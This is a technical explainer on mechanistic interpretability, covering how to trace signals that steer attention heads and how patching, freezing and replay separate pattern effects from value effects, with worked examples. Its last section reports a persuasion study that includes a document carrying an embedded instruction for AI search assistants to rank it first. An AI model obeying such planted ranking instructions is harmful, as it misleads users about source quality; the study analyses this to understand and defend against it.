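Franco and Crovella report that the resulting subspaces are consistently small. Removing the signals affected the model's performance but barely changed the residual stream's direction. The method also found control signals that keep attention on sinks. On indirect object prompts, these signals acted through the source token in GPT-2 small and through the destination token in Google's Gemma-2 2B. A sink can evidently depend on what a model writes into the queries as well as on the key at the sink.

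The same work claims that these signals reveal "a surprising degree of global coordination" across attention heads. A signal at a sink could produce such coordination, because one vector at the start token can enter the keys of many heads. But finding a control signal for each of those heads separately would not establish it, because the signals could come from different components or lie along different directions at the same token.

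#### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced the linear substitute with the head's real attention weight. Their method, ACC++, has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, where the head attends from one to the other.
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components.
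3. Project each output onto each of the head's query directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove the candidates with the largest effects until the weight falls below a threshold.

The method handles the source side the same way, using key directions. Step 4 uses Integrated Gradients for its estimate, adding up the attention weight's sensitivity to a candidate along a path from a baseline to the actual input. To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards through the model.

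Rotary position encoding normally gives a head a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. The team applies the rotation to the token vectors instead, so each head has a single matrix to decompose.

ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than the 2025 method (ACC) on indirect object prompts. In these graphs, nodes are components and edges are signals. The last column gives the share of signals that passed a test of whether a short description fits them.

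| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Across all tasks and models, the number of nodes fell by 38 percent (Pythia in this table) to 93 percent (Gemma on a task about gendered pronouns). Most signals used only one singular direction.

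A smaller graph is easier to read, but it may leave out signals that support the attention. ACC++ stops removing candidates once the attention weight falls below the threshold, and the remaining candidates may still contribute. Counting the writers in one of these graphs therefore includes only the signals whose removal was enough to bring the weight below the threshold, and the true number could be higher. The method also recalculates one head's attention without rerunning the model, so it does not test how removing the signals affects other heads. In separate experiments, removing groups of signals often affected task performance. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

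To describe each signal, Franco and colleagues collected texts in which it was strong and asked a language model for a short description. A model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones, and the signal counted as interpretable if the difference was statistically reliable. This is a modest requirement, because even a vague description can fit those texts somewhat more often than random ones. The researchers call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

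#### Two name orders in the same circuit

ACC++ showed that GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6 writes the same feature at the final "to". The name mover L9H9 then attends to "Kelly" because the two match.

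Earlier work described this same mechanism as inhibition, in which Jack's score is lowered rather than Kelly's raised. When Kelly and Jack are the only two candidates, raising Kelly's score has the same effect as lowering Jack's by the same amount.

When the name to output comes first, the descriptions of L9H9's incoming signals are more general and refer to parallel or repeated structures. The combined signals for the two orders also point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). Franco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of two different mechanisms. But Merullo and colleagues found that opposite ends of a single line selected opposite names, so some of the difference could be one variable taking two values. The negative cosine similarity is consistent with both explanations.

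### Pairs of features and frozen attention patterns

The previous-token signal makes a gap in Anthropic's attribution graphs easy to see. These graphs explain a prediction through features, learned directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. An edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. Features at different positions connect through attention heads, and the original method froze the heads' attention patterns to make each edge linear.

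For features with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $f_s$ and $f_t$, the contribution that passes through one head is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(f_t^\top W_{OV}\, f_s\right) A_{ts}$$

The attention weight $A_{ts}$ is a fixed number in the graph, so the graph can show what the head copied (value-mediated effects) but not why it attended to that position (pattern-mediated effects).

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The original graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but did not show how the model had selected that token.

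Their solution, QK attributions, splits attention scores into products of features. They train sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream as a sum of a small number of active features. If $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and $a_m(i)$ is its activation at position $i$, the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_m \sum_n a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\, \left(f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n\right) + \text{(bias and error terms)}$$

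Each term measures how much a destination feature and a source feature contribute together. The bias and error terms cover the part of the residual stream that the features don't explain.

Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to an edge. In their original graphs, an edge could pass through a chain of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grew exponentially with the distance between features. Using features at every layer breaks these chains into single steps.

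#### What draws attention to "Sally"

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" and written the information that the previous token was "Aunt". These earlier heads behaved like previous-token heads, but their attention scores came mainly from a first name at the destination matching a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the source.

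One head can also use several matches at once. When a prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other separately. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little to the attention score. Explaining the score therefore requires at least two pairs of directions.

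To test the mechanism, the researchers selected the heads that contributed most to copying "Sally", roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" for these heads only, without changing what the heads copied. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

The researchers suspect that so many heads had to be edited because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start doing so. When the attention patterns of all unedited heads were frozen, editing fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect.

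Similar features determine answers to multiple-choice questions. For a question about the end of the Second World War, a fairly small group of heads attended to the option whose tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. Weakening this feature at the correct option and adding it to a different option changed the model's answer.

QK attributions explain individual scores, but not how the softmax compares those scores across positions. The method also calculates negative contributions, but researchers have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. ACC++ accounts for this competition between positions directly. QK attributions make shared signals easier to find, because all heads that read a given layer read the same features, and researchers can easily see when two heads respond to the same one. Singular vectors differ from head to head, so researchers have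 to compare them before treating them as the same signal.

### When do similar directions amount to one signal?

If the decompositions of ten heads contain similar key directions, one writer may be sending the same information to all ten, but the similarity could also have other causes. Measuring how much the directions overlap, checking whether the heads reuse the same written signal, and intervening on the readers jointly each rule out some of these other causes.

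Cosine similarity is the usual measure of overlap between two heads' directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a value of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance, but it is still a weak connection. If a writer adds a vector of length 5 along one head's key direction, the component along the other head's key direction is only 1. When each head uses several directions, the comparison should be between the subspaces they span, because the individual singular vectors may be rotated relative to one another.

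High overlap shows that the same write could reach both heads. It doesn't show that any component writes in the shared direction, or that both heads use that direction on the same text. One head might use it at names and the other at punctuation, with a different component writing to it in each case. Both heads might also respond to something in the token embeddings, with no earlier head involved.

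Low overlap does not rule out a shared writer either, because the two heads could read different parts of its output.

The result is stronger if the same component writes along the same direction in traces for many reading heads and many texts. This shows that the model writes something along that direction and that several heads' attention depends on it.

Traces that contain the same heads don't necessarily contain the same signals. Franco and colleagues traced indirect object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to a language. The traces grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar traces, though this pattern is tentative because there were only six pairs of languages.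 In GPT-2 small, the head L9H9 takes part in the circuit for both name orders but receives different signals in each.

Separate traces also don't show whether the heads that read a signal would respond together, because each trace removes a signal from one head's input and leaves every other head untouched.

The most direct test is a joint intervention, which changes the writing head's output once, along the proposed direction, and records the attention of every head that might read the signal. If these heads share the signal, their attention scores should shift by the amounts predicted from their own QK matrices. An equally large change along another direction in that output should have much less effect. Otherwise, the heads may be sensitive to any disturbance at that position.

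The experiments on indirect objects and on Aunt Sally each cover a different part of this test. Merullo and colleagues changed known writers along known directions, but recorded the attention of one name mover. They report that the choice of name mover made little difference, which suggests that the others read the signal too. But the name movers are a small group of heads with the same function, so the inhibition signal has a narrower set of readers than the previous-token signal. Kamath and colleagues changed one type of feature for many readers at once, and the prediction depended on it. But they made the change inside the readers' QK circuits, so the experiment did not test whether a few components had written the feature.

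A joint intervention also has to separate heads that read the signal from heads that only respond to those readers. If the inhibition signal changes L9H9's output, that output could change the attention of a name mover in layer 10, even if the name mover does not read the signal itself. Conversely, a later head may read the signal but appear unaffected because of compensation, where a change in another head's output cancels the shift in the later head's attention.

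## How can the effect through attention patterns be separated from the direct effect?

Researchers can find which later heads respond to a signal by changing an early head's output and recording where the later heads attend. This doesn't show how much those shifts in attention affect the prediction, because the early head's output can also affect the prediction directly and change what later heads copy. To separate these effects, researchers run the model several times, let the signal through on some routes but not others, and compare the results.

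### An example with one reader

Suppose a writer sends a signal to a single reader, which splits its attention between two tokens, A and B. The outcome is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. With the signal off, the reader gives each token half its attention. Attending only to A would add 2 to the logit difference and attending only to B would subtract 2, so with an even split the reader adds nothing overall.

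Turning the signal on moves the attention to 0.9 and 0.1, raises A's value from 2 to 3, and adds 0.2 directly. The example has no MLPs, and normalisation plays no part. If $d$ is the direct contribution, $a$ the attention weights and $v$ the values, the logit difference is

$$Y = d + a_A v_A + a_B v_B$$

Each of the three changes can be on or off, which gives eight possible runs.

| Routes that carry the signal | Calculation | Logit difference |
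|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 | 0 |
| Direct | 0.2 + 0 | 0.2 |
| Values | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 | 0.5 |
| Patterns | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 | 1.6 |
| Direct and values | 0.2 + 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct and patterns | 0.2 + 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Values and patterns | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.2 + 2.5 | 2.7 |

Every effect is a difference between two of these runs. Let $Y(1,0,0)$ be the run in which only the direct route carries the signal, $Y(0,1,0)$ the one with only the values, and $Y(0,0,1)$ the one with only the patterns. Then:

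- Total effect: $Y(1,1,1) - Y(0,0,0) = 2.7$
- Direct effect: $Y(1,0,0) - Y(0,0,0) = 0.2$
- Value-mediated effect: $Y(0,1,0) - Y(0,0,0) = 0.5$
- Pattern-mediated effect: $Y(0,0,1) - Y(0,0,0) = 1.6$

The three separate effects add up to 2.3, which is 0.4 less than the total. The difference is an interaction between patterns and values. The signal moves an extra 0.4 of the reader's attention to A and also increases A's value by 1, so the product, 0.4 × 1, appears only when both changes happen together. Splitting this 0.4 evenly between the pattern and value routes would make the effects add up to 2.7, but the even split is a convention.

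In a real model, MLPs are a fourth route with a switch of their own, and they can interact with the other three.

An equation in Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, shows why the definitions need two runs. If $a$ is a head's output, $W_U$ the unembedding and $R$ everything the model computes afterwards, then, leaving out layer normalisation,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, a + W_U\, R(a)$$

Wendler calls the first term the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. But the later layers would compute something even if the head wrote nothing, so $R(0)$ is not zero. The head's indirect effect is therefore the change in the second term between a run with the head's output and a run without it.

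### Full patching

Full patching measures the total effect.

1. Run the model with the signal on and save the writer's output.
2. Run it with the signal off and record the logit difference.
3. Run it with the signal off again, replace the writer's output with the saved one, and recompute everything after it.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 2 from the one in step 3.

In the example, the result is 2.7. Ordinary ablation makes the same comparison in reverse. It starts with the signal on and removes the writer's output, which lowers the logit difference by 2.7.

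### Direct-path patching

For the direct effect, the change in the writer's output has to skip all later heads and MLPs.

1. Save the writer's output at the final position with the signal on ($w^{\text{on}}$) and off ($w^{\text{off}}$).
2. Take the final residual stream from the signal-off run and add $w^{\text{on}} - w^{\text{off}}$ to it.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation with the divisor from the signal-off run, then the unembedding.
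4. Subtract the original signal-off logit difference.

If $u$ is the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, with the fixed parts of layer normalisation folded in, and $\sigma^{\text{off}}$ is the divisor, the result is

$$\frac{u^\top (w^{\text{on}} - w^{\text{off}})}{\sigma^{\text{off}}}$$

This is 0.2 in the example. Computing a component's contribution to the logits this way is called direct logit attribution. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that taking the difference between a component's direct logit attributions in two runs gives the same result as a direct-path patch to the logits.

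Step 3 can change the answer considerably. Suppose other components contribute 2 to the logit difference, and the writer's vector adds 0.2 but also increases the divisor by 5 percent. The direct effect is 0.2 with the old divisor. With the new one, the logit difference is 2.2 / 1.05 = 2.095, so the effect is only 0.095, mostly because the larger divisor shrinks what the other components wrote. Nanda considers a constant divisor reasonable if normalisation isn't a meaningful part of the model's computation, but whether it is remains an open question.

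### Path patching into a query, key or value

The study that mapped the indirect object circuit, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), introduced path patching. Its procedure uses four runs to test whether a writer affects one particular input of a reader. With the signal initially off, it works like this:

1. Run the model with the signal on and save the writer's output.
2. Run it with the signal off, save every head's output, and record the logit difference.
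3. Run it with the signal off again, using the writer's signal-on output but holding all other heads' outputs at their signal-off values. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Save the query, key or value that the reader would compute in this run.
4. Run it with the signal off a last time. Replace only the reader's query, key or value with the saved one, and recompute everything after it.
5. Subtract the logit difference in step 2 from the one in step 4.

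The third run stops the signal from reaching the reader through other heads. The fourth lets the reader's new output affect the rest of the model normally, including the attention patterns of heads in later layers.

In the example, if the signal moves attention through A's key, patching the key gives 1.6, patching the value gives 0.5, and patching the query gives 0. When a writer contributes to both the query and the key, patching them separately misses part of its effect on attention, because one term in the attention score depends on the writer through both the query and the key and reaches its signal-on value only when both change.

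The original experiments swapped the roles of the two inputs, starting from a normal prompt and inserting one head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names. An important route therefore appeared as a drop in the logit difference. Patching the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8. Patching the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John" identified two previous-token heads, L4H11 and L2H2.

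It is useful to measure the effect through each input separately because these effects can have opposite signs. The duplicate-token heads L3H0 and L0H1 affected the logit difference in one direction through the S-inhibition heads' values and in the opposite direction through those heads' keys. A full patch would measure only the net effect.

The same procedure can use the final residual stream as the receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls the result a direct effect, but its third run recomputes the MLPs, so the result includes routes from the writer through MLPs to the output. The narrower definition used here excludes those routes. Two studies can report different direct effects for the same head if only one of them holds the MLPs fixed.

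#### When heads share keys

In many recent models, several heads use the same keys and values but compute their own queries, so replacing a shared key would affect all of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, avoids this by recomputing the attention scores of one head at a time. Four heads share each set of keys in the model it studies, and while one head's scores are recomputed, the other three continue to use the original keys.

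Its value patch keeps the head's own attention weights $\alpha_s$ and changes only the values at chosen source tokens:

$$o' = o + \sum_{s \in S} \alpha_s\,(v_s^{\text{new}} - v_s)$$

where $o$ is the head's original output. In the worked example, this gives 0 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5, the value-mediated effect with the signal-off pattern.

### Pattern-preserving ablation

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways to ablate a head. A full ablation removes all its effects, while a pattern-preserving ablation keeps its effect on later heads' attention patterns and removes its effect on their outputs.

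1. Run the model normally, with the signal on, and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the writer's output set to zero, and force every later head to use its saved pattern.
3. Recompute what the heads copy, along with the MLPs and layer normalisation.
4. Compare the two runs.

In the example, the first run gives 2.7. The second run keeps the attention at 0.9 and 0.1 but returns A's value to 2 and removes the direct contribution, which gives 1.6. This ablation lowers the result by 1.1, while a full ablation lowers it by 2.7. The difference between these reductions, 1.6, is the pattern-mediated effect.

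Pattern-preserving ablation can miss an important head's effect. If a previous-token head affects the output only by changing where induction heads attend, ablating it while keeping the attention patterns fixed leaves the output unchanged, so its measured effect is zero. The main table in Olsson and colleagues shows only pattern-preserving ablations, so later heads may still depend on a head that scores low there.

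### Pattern freezing and pattern replay

Freezing tests how much of an effect survives when attention cannot change.

1. Run the model with the signal off and save the readers' attention patterns.
2. Insert the writer's signal-on output, as in full patching, but force the readers to use the saved patterns.
3. Recompute everything else and subtract the signal-off logit difference.

The example gives 0.7, which consists of the direct and value-mediated effects. Full patching gave 2.7, so freezing the pattern removes 2.0.

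Replay tests how much the change in attention can do by itself.

1. Insert the writer's signal-on output and save the readers' resulting attention patterns.
2. Run the model with the signal off and without the patch, but force the readers to use those patterns.
3. Let the readers copy the values from the current run, recompute everything after them, and subtract the signal-off logit difference.

In the example, the pattern effect is 2.0 when measured by freezing and 1.6 when measured by replay. The estimates differ because freezing removes the shift in attention when A has a value of 3, while replay adds the shift when A has a value of 2. The difference of 0.4 is the interaction.

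Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used both procedures in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* to study why a misleading passage makes a model choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They compared each passage with a version that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person". They then patched the attention output at the answer-option tokens, one earlier layer at a time, and froze or replayed the attention patterns of selected later heads. They did this in both directions, inserting the misleading signal into the anonymised prompt and removing it from the original one.

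Sun and colleagues replaced attention only at the prompt's last token and only in the selected heads. Other heads could still respond to the patch, and the selected heads could still change their attention at earlier positions. Any effect that remains after freezing may therefore include effects through these other attention patterns, as well as through the direct, value and MLP routes.

The replayed pattern comes from a run on the same prompt with a patched writer, so it contains only the changes in attention that the patch caused. A pattern copied from the other prompt would include every difference in attention between the two prompts, whatever its cause. Copying would also fail when the prompts have different numbers of tokens, as was the case for about two thirds of the anonymised prompts that Sun and colleagues accepted.

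A researcher can also replace a head's attention pattern with an invented one. In a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes doing this in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Making a previous-token head attend exactly one step back recovered 99 percent of the loss difference between the intact model and one without the head. For an induction head, a simple rule that attended to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65 percent, and extending the rule to two-token matches recovered another 10 percentage points. This method tests whether a simple description of a head's attention is sufficient, but it doesn't identify which component writes the signal that produces that attention.

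#### Whole rows or single weights

Freezing and replay should replace a token's entire row of attention weights. If a researcher copied only A's new weight into the signal-off run, A's weight would be 0.9 and B's would still be 0.5, so the weights would sum to 1.4 instead of 1. The logit difference would rise by 0.8, half the actual pattern effect.

Changing the scores before the softmax avoids this problem but also changes the attention to other tokens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* blocks attention to a token by giving it the most negative possible score, and the softmax then redistributes the head's attention over the remaining tokens. Blocking A this way in the signal-off run sends all the attention to B and lowers the logit difference from 0 to −2. Setting A's weight to zero after the softmax lowers it only to −1. The larger drop combines the loss of A with the effect of extra attention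 to B.

### What each procedure leaves open

| Procedure | Held fixed | Left open | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full patching | Nothing after the writer | All routes, including MLPs and the layer-norm scale | 2.7 |
| Direct-path patching | All later heads and MLPs, and the final layer-norm scale | The residual stream to the output | 0.2 |
| Path patching into a reader's key | Other heads on the way to the reader, and the reader's query and values | MLPs and layer-norm scales throughout, and everything after the reader | 1.6 |
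| Path patching into a reader's value | Other heads on the way to the reader, and the reader's pattern | MLPs and layer-norm scales throughout, and everything after the reader | 0.5 |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | All later patterns, with the signal on | Direct and value routes, MLPs and layer-norm scales | 1.1 |
| Pattern freezing | The readers' patterns, with the signal off | Direct and value routes, MLPs, layer-norm scales and any patterns not frozen | 0.7 |
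| Pattern replay | The writer's output, with the signal off, and the readers' new patterns | Everything that follows from the new patterns, including MLPs and layer-norm scales | 1.6 |

In a deep model, replay also includes effects that pass through further heads. A new pattern in a layer 17 head changes what that head writes, which can change the patterns of heads in layer 20. To confine the effect to the chosen readers' patterns, a researcher has to freeze the patterns of all other later heads during the replay.

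### Why the background run matters

Both pattern-preserving ablation and freezing measure the direct and value-mediated effects together, but one gives 1.1 and the other 0.7. Neither is wrong. The attention pattern determines how much A's higher value is worth:

- With the signal-off pattern, A gets half the attention, so the effect is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.
- With the signal-on pattern, A gets 0.9 of the attention, so the effect is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.

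These direct effects are 26 and 41 percent of the total effect. The pattern effect is 74 percent if a researcher subtracts the frozen result from the total, and 59 percent if the researcher replays the pattern. A statement such as "59 percent of the effect passes through attention patterns" is therefore incomplete without describing the background run, meaning the state of the other routes during the measurement.

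The difference can be much larger. Suppose A and B both have a value of 0 with the signal off, and the signal raises A's value to 3. Replaying the new pattern with the signal off then has no effect, because both values are still 0. But freezing the old pattern while the signal is on lowers the reader's contribution from 2.7 to 1.5, so the shift in attention adds 1.2 once A's value has changed.

The opposite can happen when either of two routes is enough to produce the result. Nanda compares the two cases to the logical operations AND and OR. If a result requires both A and B, removing either one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings back the full result, and removing only one has no effect. Replay restores a route and freezing removes one, so reporting both helps distinguish these cases.

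*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turns such comparisons into a test of a stated hypothesis. A researcher specifies which paths matter, leaves those paths on the original input, and switches all others to a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The share that the hypothesis leaves unexplained is the average change in output divided by the average change when every path is switched.

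In the example, the signal starts on. If only the attention pattern mattered, turning off the direct and value routes would still leave 2.7. It leaves 1.6, so this hypothesis explains 59 percent of the 2.7. The hypothesis that only the direct and value routes matter explains 26 percent. Together they explain 85 percent, and the remaining 15 percent is the interaction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute size of each change before averaging over prompts. Otherwise, a signal that adds 1.6 on half the prompts and subtracts 1.6 on the other half would appear to have no effect. A signed average can still help cancel effects that the researcher doesn't want to study, such as a model's preference for the more common of two names. But it measures only the net effect, so a small signed average is not evidence that a route is unused.

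### Four readers

So far the signal has had only one reader. We can divide that reader into four equal ones, each with the same attention weights as before but values a quarter as large. For each of them, A's value is 0.5 with the signal off and 0.75 with it on, and B's value is −0.5. The four together contribute as much as the original reader, so the total effect is still 2.7.

Freezing one reader's pattern reduces its contribution from 0.625 to 0.125 and leaves the other three unchanged.

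| Readers with frozen patterns | Remaining effect | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

A researcher who knew of only one reader would conclude that attention patterns account for 0.5 of the effect, when they account for 2.0. The researcher would attribute the remaining 2.2 to the direct and value-mediated routes, which contribute only 0.7. Replay also underestimates the effect through attention patterns when readers are missed, giving 0.4 if the new pattern is replayed in one reader and 1.6 if it is replayed in all four.

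The example assumes that the readers' contributions simply add up. Suppose instead that a later MLP passes on at most 1.9 of their combined output. The four readers together supply 2.5, and freezing one reduces this to 2.0. Both totals exceed the limit, so freezing one reader has no measurable effect. Real heads can also compensate for one another, which hides the effect of a single intervention.

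A shared signal has many readers by definition, so the attention patterns of the whole group have to be frozen. Freezing every later head's pattern blocks all effects that pass through attention patterns, including those through heads that respond only to other readers. Freezing smaller groups then shows which heads account for the difference. Sun and colleagues did a version of this, using the same prompts and patches for each group. In Llama-3 8B, for example, they compared their main head in layer 17 alone, four other heads in layers 15 and 17, and all five together. Across the models they tested this way, the additional heads alone generally accounted for less of the effect than the main head did. The two groups together generally accounted for more, though the gain varied.

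Choosing readers by their individual effects is risky for the same reason. If the MLP in the example hides the effect of freezing any one reader, a search that freezes heads one at a time will miss all four. Replaying patterns one at a time would find them, because each pattern adds 0.4 when the signal is off and the total is far below the limit.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

A model with hundreds of heads has tens of thousands of writer-reader pairs, and each reader has three inputs. Testing them all by path patching takes a very large number of runs. Attribution patching estimates the results from gradients instead. It multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation:

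$$\Delta Y \approx (x^{\text{on}} - x^{\text{off}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x}\right|_{\text{off}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the numbers for every activation. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head and position separately in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

In the single-reader example, the slope is 2 for the attention on A, −2 for the attention on B, 0.5 for A's value and 1 for the direct contribution. The estimates are therefore exactly 1.6 for the attention pattern, 0.5 for A's value and 0.2 for the direct contribution. They add up to 2.3 because each slope is calculated with everything else as it was with the signal off, so the method cannot detect the interaction.

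The estimate also depends on the starting attention pattern. Moving attention from an even split to 0.9 and 0.1 requires raising A's score relative to B's by about 2.2. At an even split, the slope of the logit difference with respect to that score gap is 1, so the estimate from the scores is 2.2 rather than 1.6. This straight-line estimate ignores the flattening of the softmax as A's share approaches one. If a head instead starts with almost all its attention on one token, the slope is near zero and the method can miss a large change. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, which ordinary patching can then check.

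### Edges and whole paths

Path patching into a reader isolates the route up to that reader but lets everything after it respond. It is a form of edge patching, where an edge is the connection between two components. An edge's score therefore combines the effects through all the routes that continue from it.

This can mislead if, for example, a later MLP subtracts 20 percent of whatever the single reader in the earlier example writes. When the signal reaches both the reader's pattern and its values, the reader's output rises from 0 to 2.5. That adds 2.5 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.5 through the MLP, so the edge from writer to reader scores 2.0. Measuring the two paths separately would show that the direct path helps the right answer while the path through the MLP works against it.

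Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues isolate paths by giving each one its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out with a separate copy for each path, the network computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are the same, this is the original network. Changing only $x_3$ tests the path through both layers, while changing only $x_1$ tests the path that goes through the first layer and then straight to the output. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ changes both at once.

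Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, compute the effect of a single path more cheaply. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change from one component to the next. For a path from component $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the change in $a$'s output, $\Delta_a$. This is minus the original output if the aim is to remove the path, or the difference between two inputs if the aim is to replace it.
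2. Add $\Delta_a$ to the original input of $b$ and calculate how much $b$'s output changes: $\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$.
3. Do the same for $c$: $\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$.
4. Add $\Delta_c$ to the original final residual stream and calculate the new logits.

Only the components on the path have to run again. The rest of each component's input keeps its original value, so no other path contributes to the change. In the MLP example, the path from the writer through the reader to the output scores 2.5, and the path that also includes the MLP scores −0.5.

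The formulas treat a head as a single function of its input, so isolating a path does not separate the effect through attention patterns from the effect through values. A change that enters the head can affect both where it attends and what it copies, and the score of 2.5 in the example includes both effects and their interaction. Separating them requires treating the head's query, key and value as different inputs, as path patching does. Path scores also may not add up to the total effect, because two paths that meet at the same head or MLP can interact.

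The number of paths grows exponentially with the model's depth, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend only paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, their search found 97.5 percent of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6 percent of its edges. A lower threshold finds more of the circuit, but the computation required rises exponentially.

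They also compared their method with edge patching on a benchmark that scores how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The version of their method that replaces a path with its value on another input scored 2.24 on GPT-2 small, close to edge patching's 2.30. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.35, compared with 1.21 for edge patching. They suspect their search found too few edges in the larger model.

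The benchmark is a poor test of whether isolating paths is more accurate, because it accepts only scores for edges. Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by summing the scores of all the paths that use it. In the example, the path scores of 2.5 and −0.5 would add up to 2.0 for the edge from writer to reader, the same score that edge patching gives.

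## How much of an early head's effect runs through later attention patterns?

In the invented example with one reader, attention patterns accounted for 59 or 74 percent of the effect, depending on the procedure. Measurements in real models vary even more. The most detailed ones come from the persuasion study by Sun and colleagues, which traces a signal from early attention layers to a feature on the answer options, and from there to a few middle-layer heads that attend to one option and copy it. These heads' influence comes mostly from where they attend. In two other studies from 2026, the copied content often matters more.

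### Where a misleading passage takes effect

In one question from the persuasion study, Llama-3 8B correctly chooses Ferdinand Magellan from four explorers, and the misleading passage argues for Christopher Columbus. The full set has 489 factual questions, each with nine passages that appeal to logic, credibility or emotion. The passages changed correct answers to wrong ones in 34 percent of cases for Gemma-3 12B and 63 percent for OLMo-2 7B, with the other two models in between.

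For the patching experiments, the researchers kept only cases in which the model switched to the answer argued for in the passage. They also required the chosen answer to lead by at least 10 percentage points both with and without the passage, which excluded near ties. This left 142 to 483 cases per model. The results therefore describe how successful persuasion works and don't measure how often persuasion succeeds.

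In a second task, the model chooses the best of four web documents for a search query. In the altered prompt, one document also contains an instruction for AI search assistants to rank it above the others.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran each model on the misleading prompt and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a neutral prompt. In Llama-3, replacing the output of L17H24 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points, compared with 12.00 points for the next most influential head. The researchers call heads like L17H24 decision heads. They then replaced only the attention pattern of each decision head and left its values as they were in the misleading run. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the original answer, in percentage points.

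| Decision head | Factual questions, whole output | Factual questions, pattern only | Choosing a source, whole output | Choosing a source, pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 32.19 | 31.91 |
| Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 27.57 | 22.91 |
| OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 21.17 | 21.31 |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 28.00 | 19.93 | 13.85 | 13.43 |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 36.01 | 28.16 | 10.27 | 10.48 |

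The pattern alone has 71 to 89 percent of the whole output's effect on factual questions and 83 to 102 percent on source selection. The excess over 100 percent is within the margin of error.

These ratios are only approximate shares, partly because the patch covered just the attention to the answer choices and, in the second task, the documents, leaving out any change in attention to the rest of the prompt. The ratios also depend on the scale. On factual questions, the pattern's share rises from 89 to 95 percent for Llama-3 and from 74 to 81 percent for OLMo-2 when effects are measured in logits instead of probabilities. There was no matching patch of the values alone, so the remainder could be a value effect, an interaction between patterns and values, or both.

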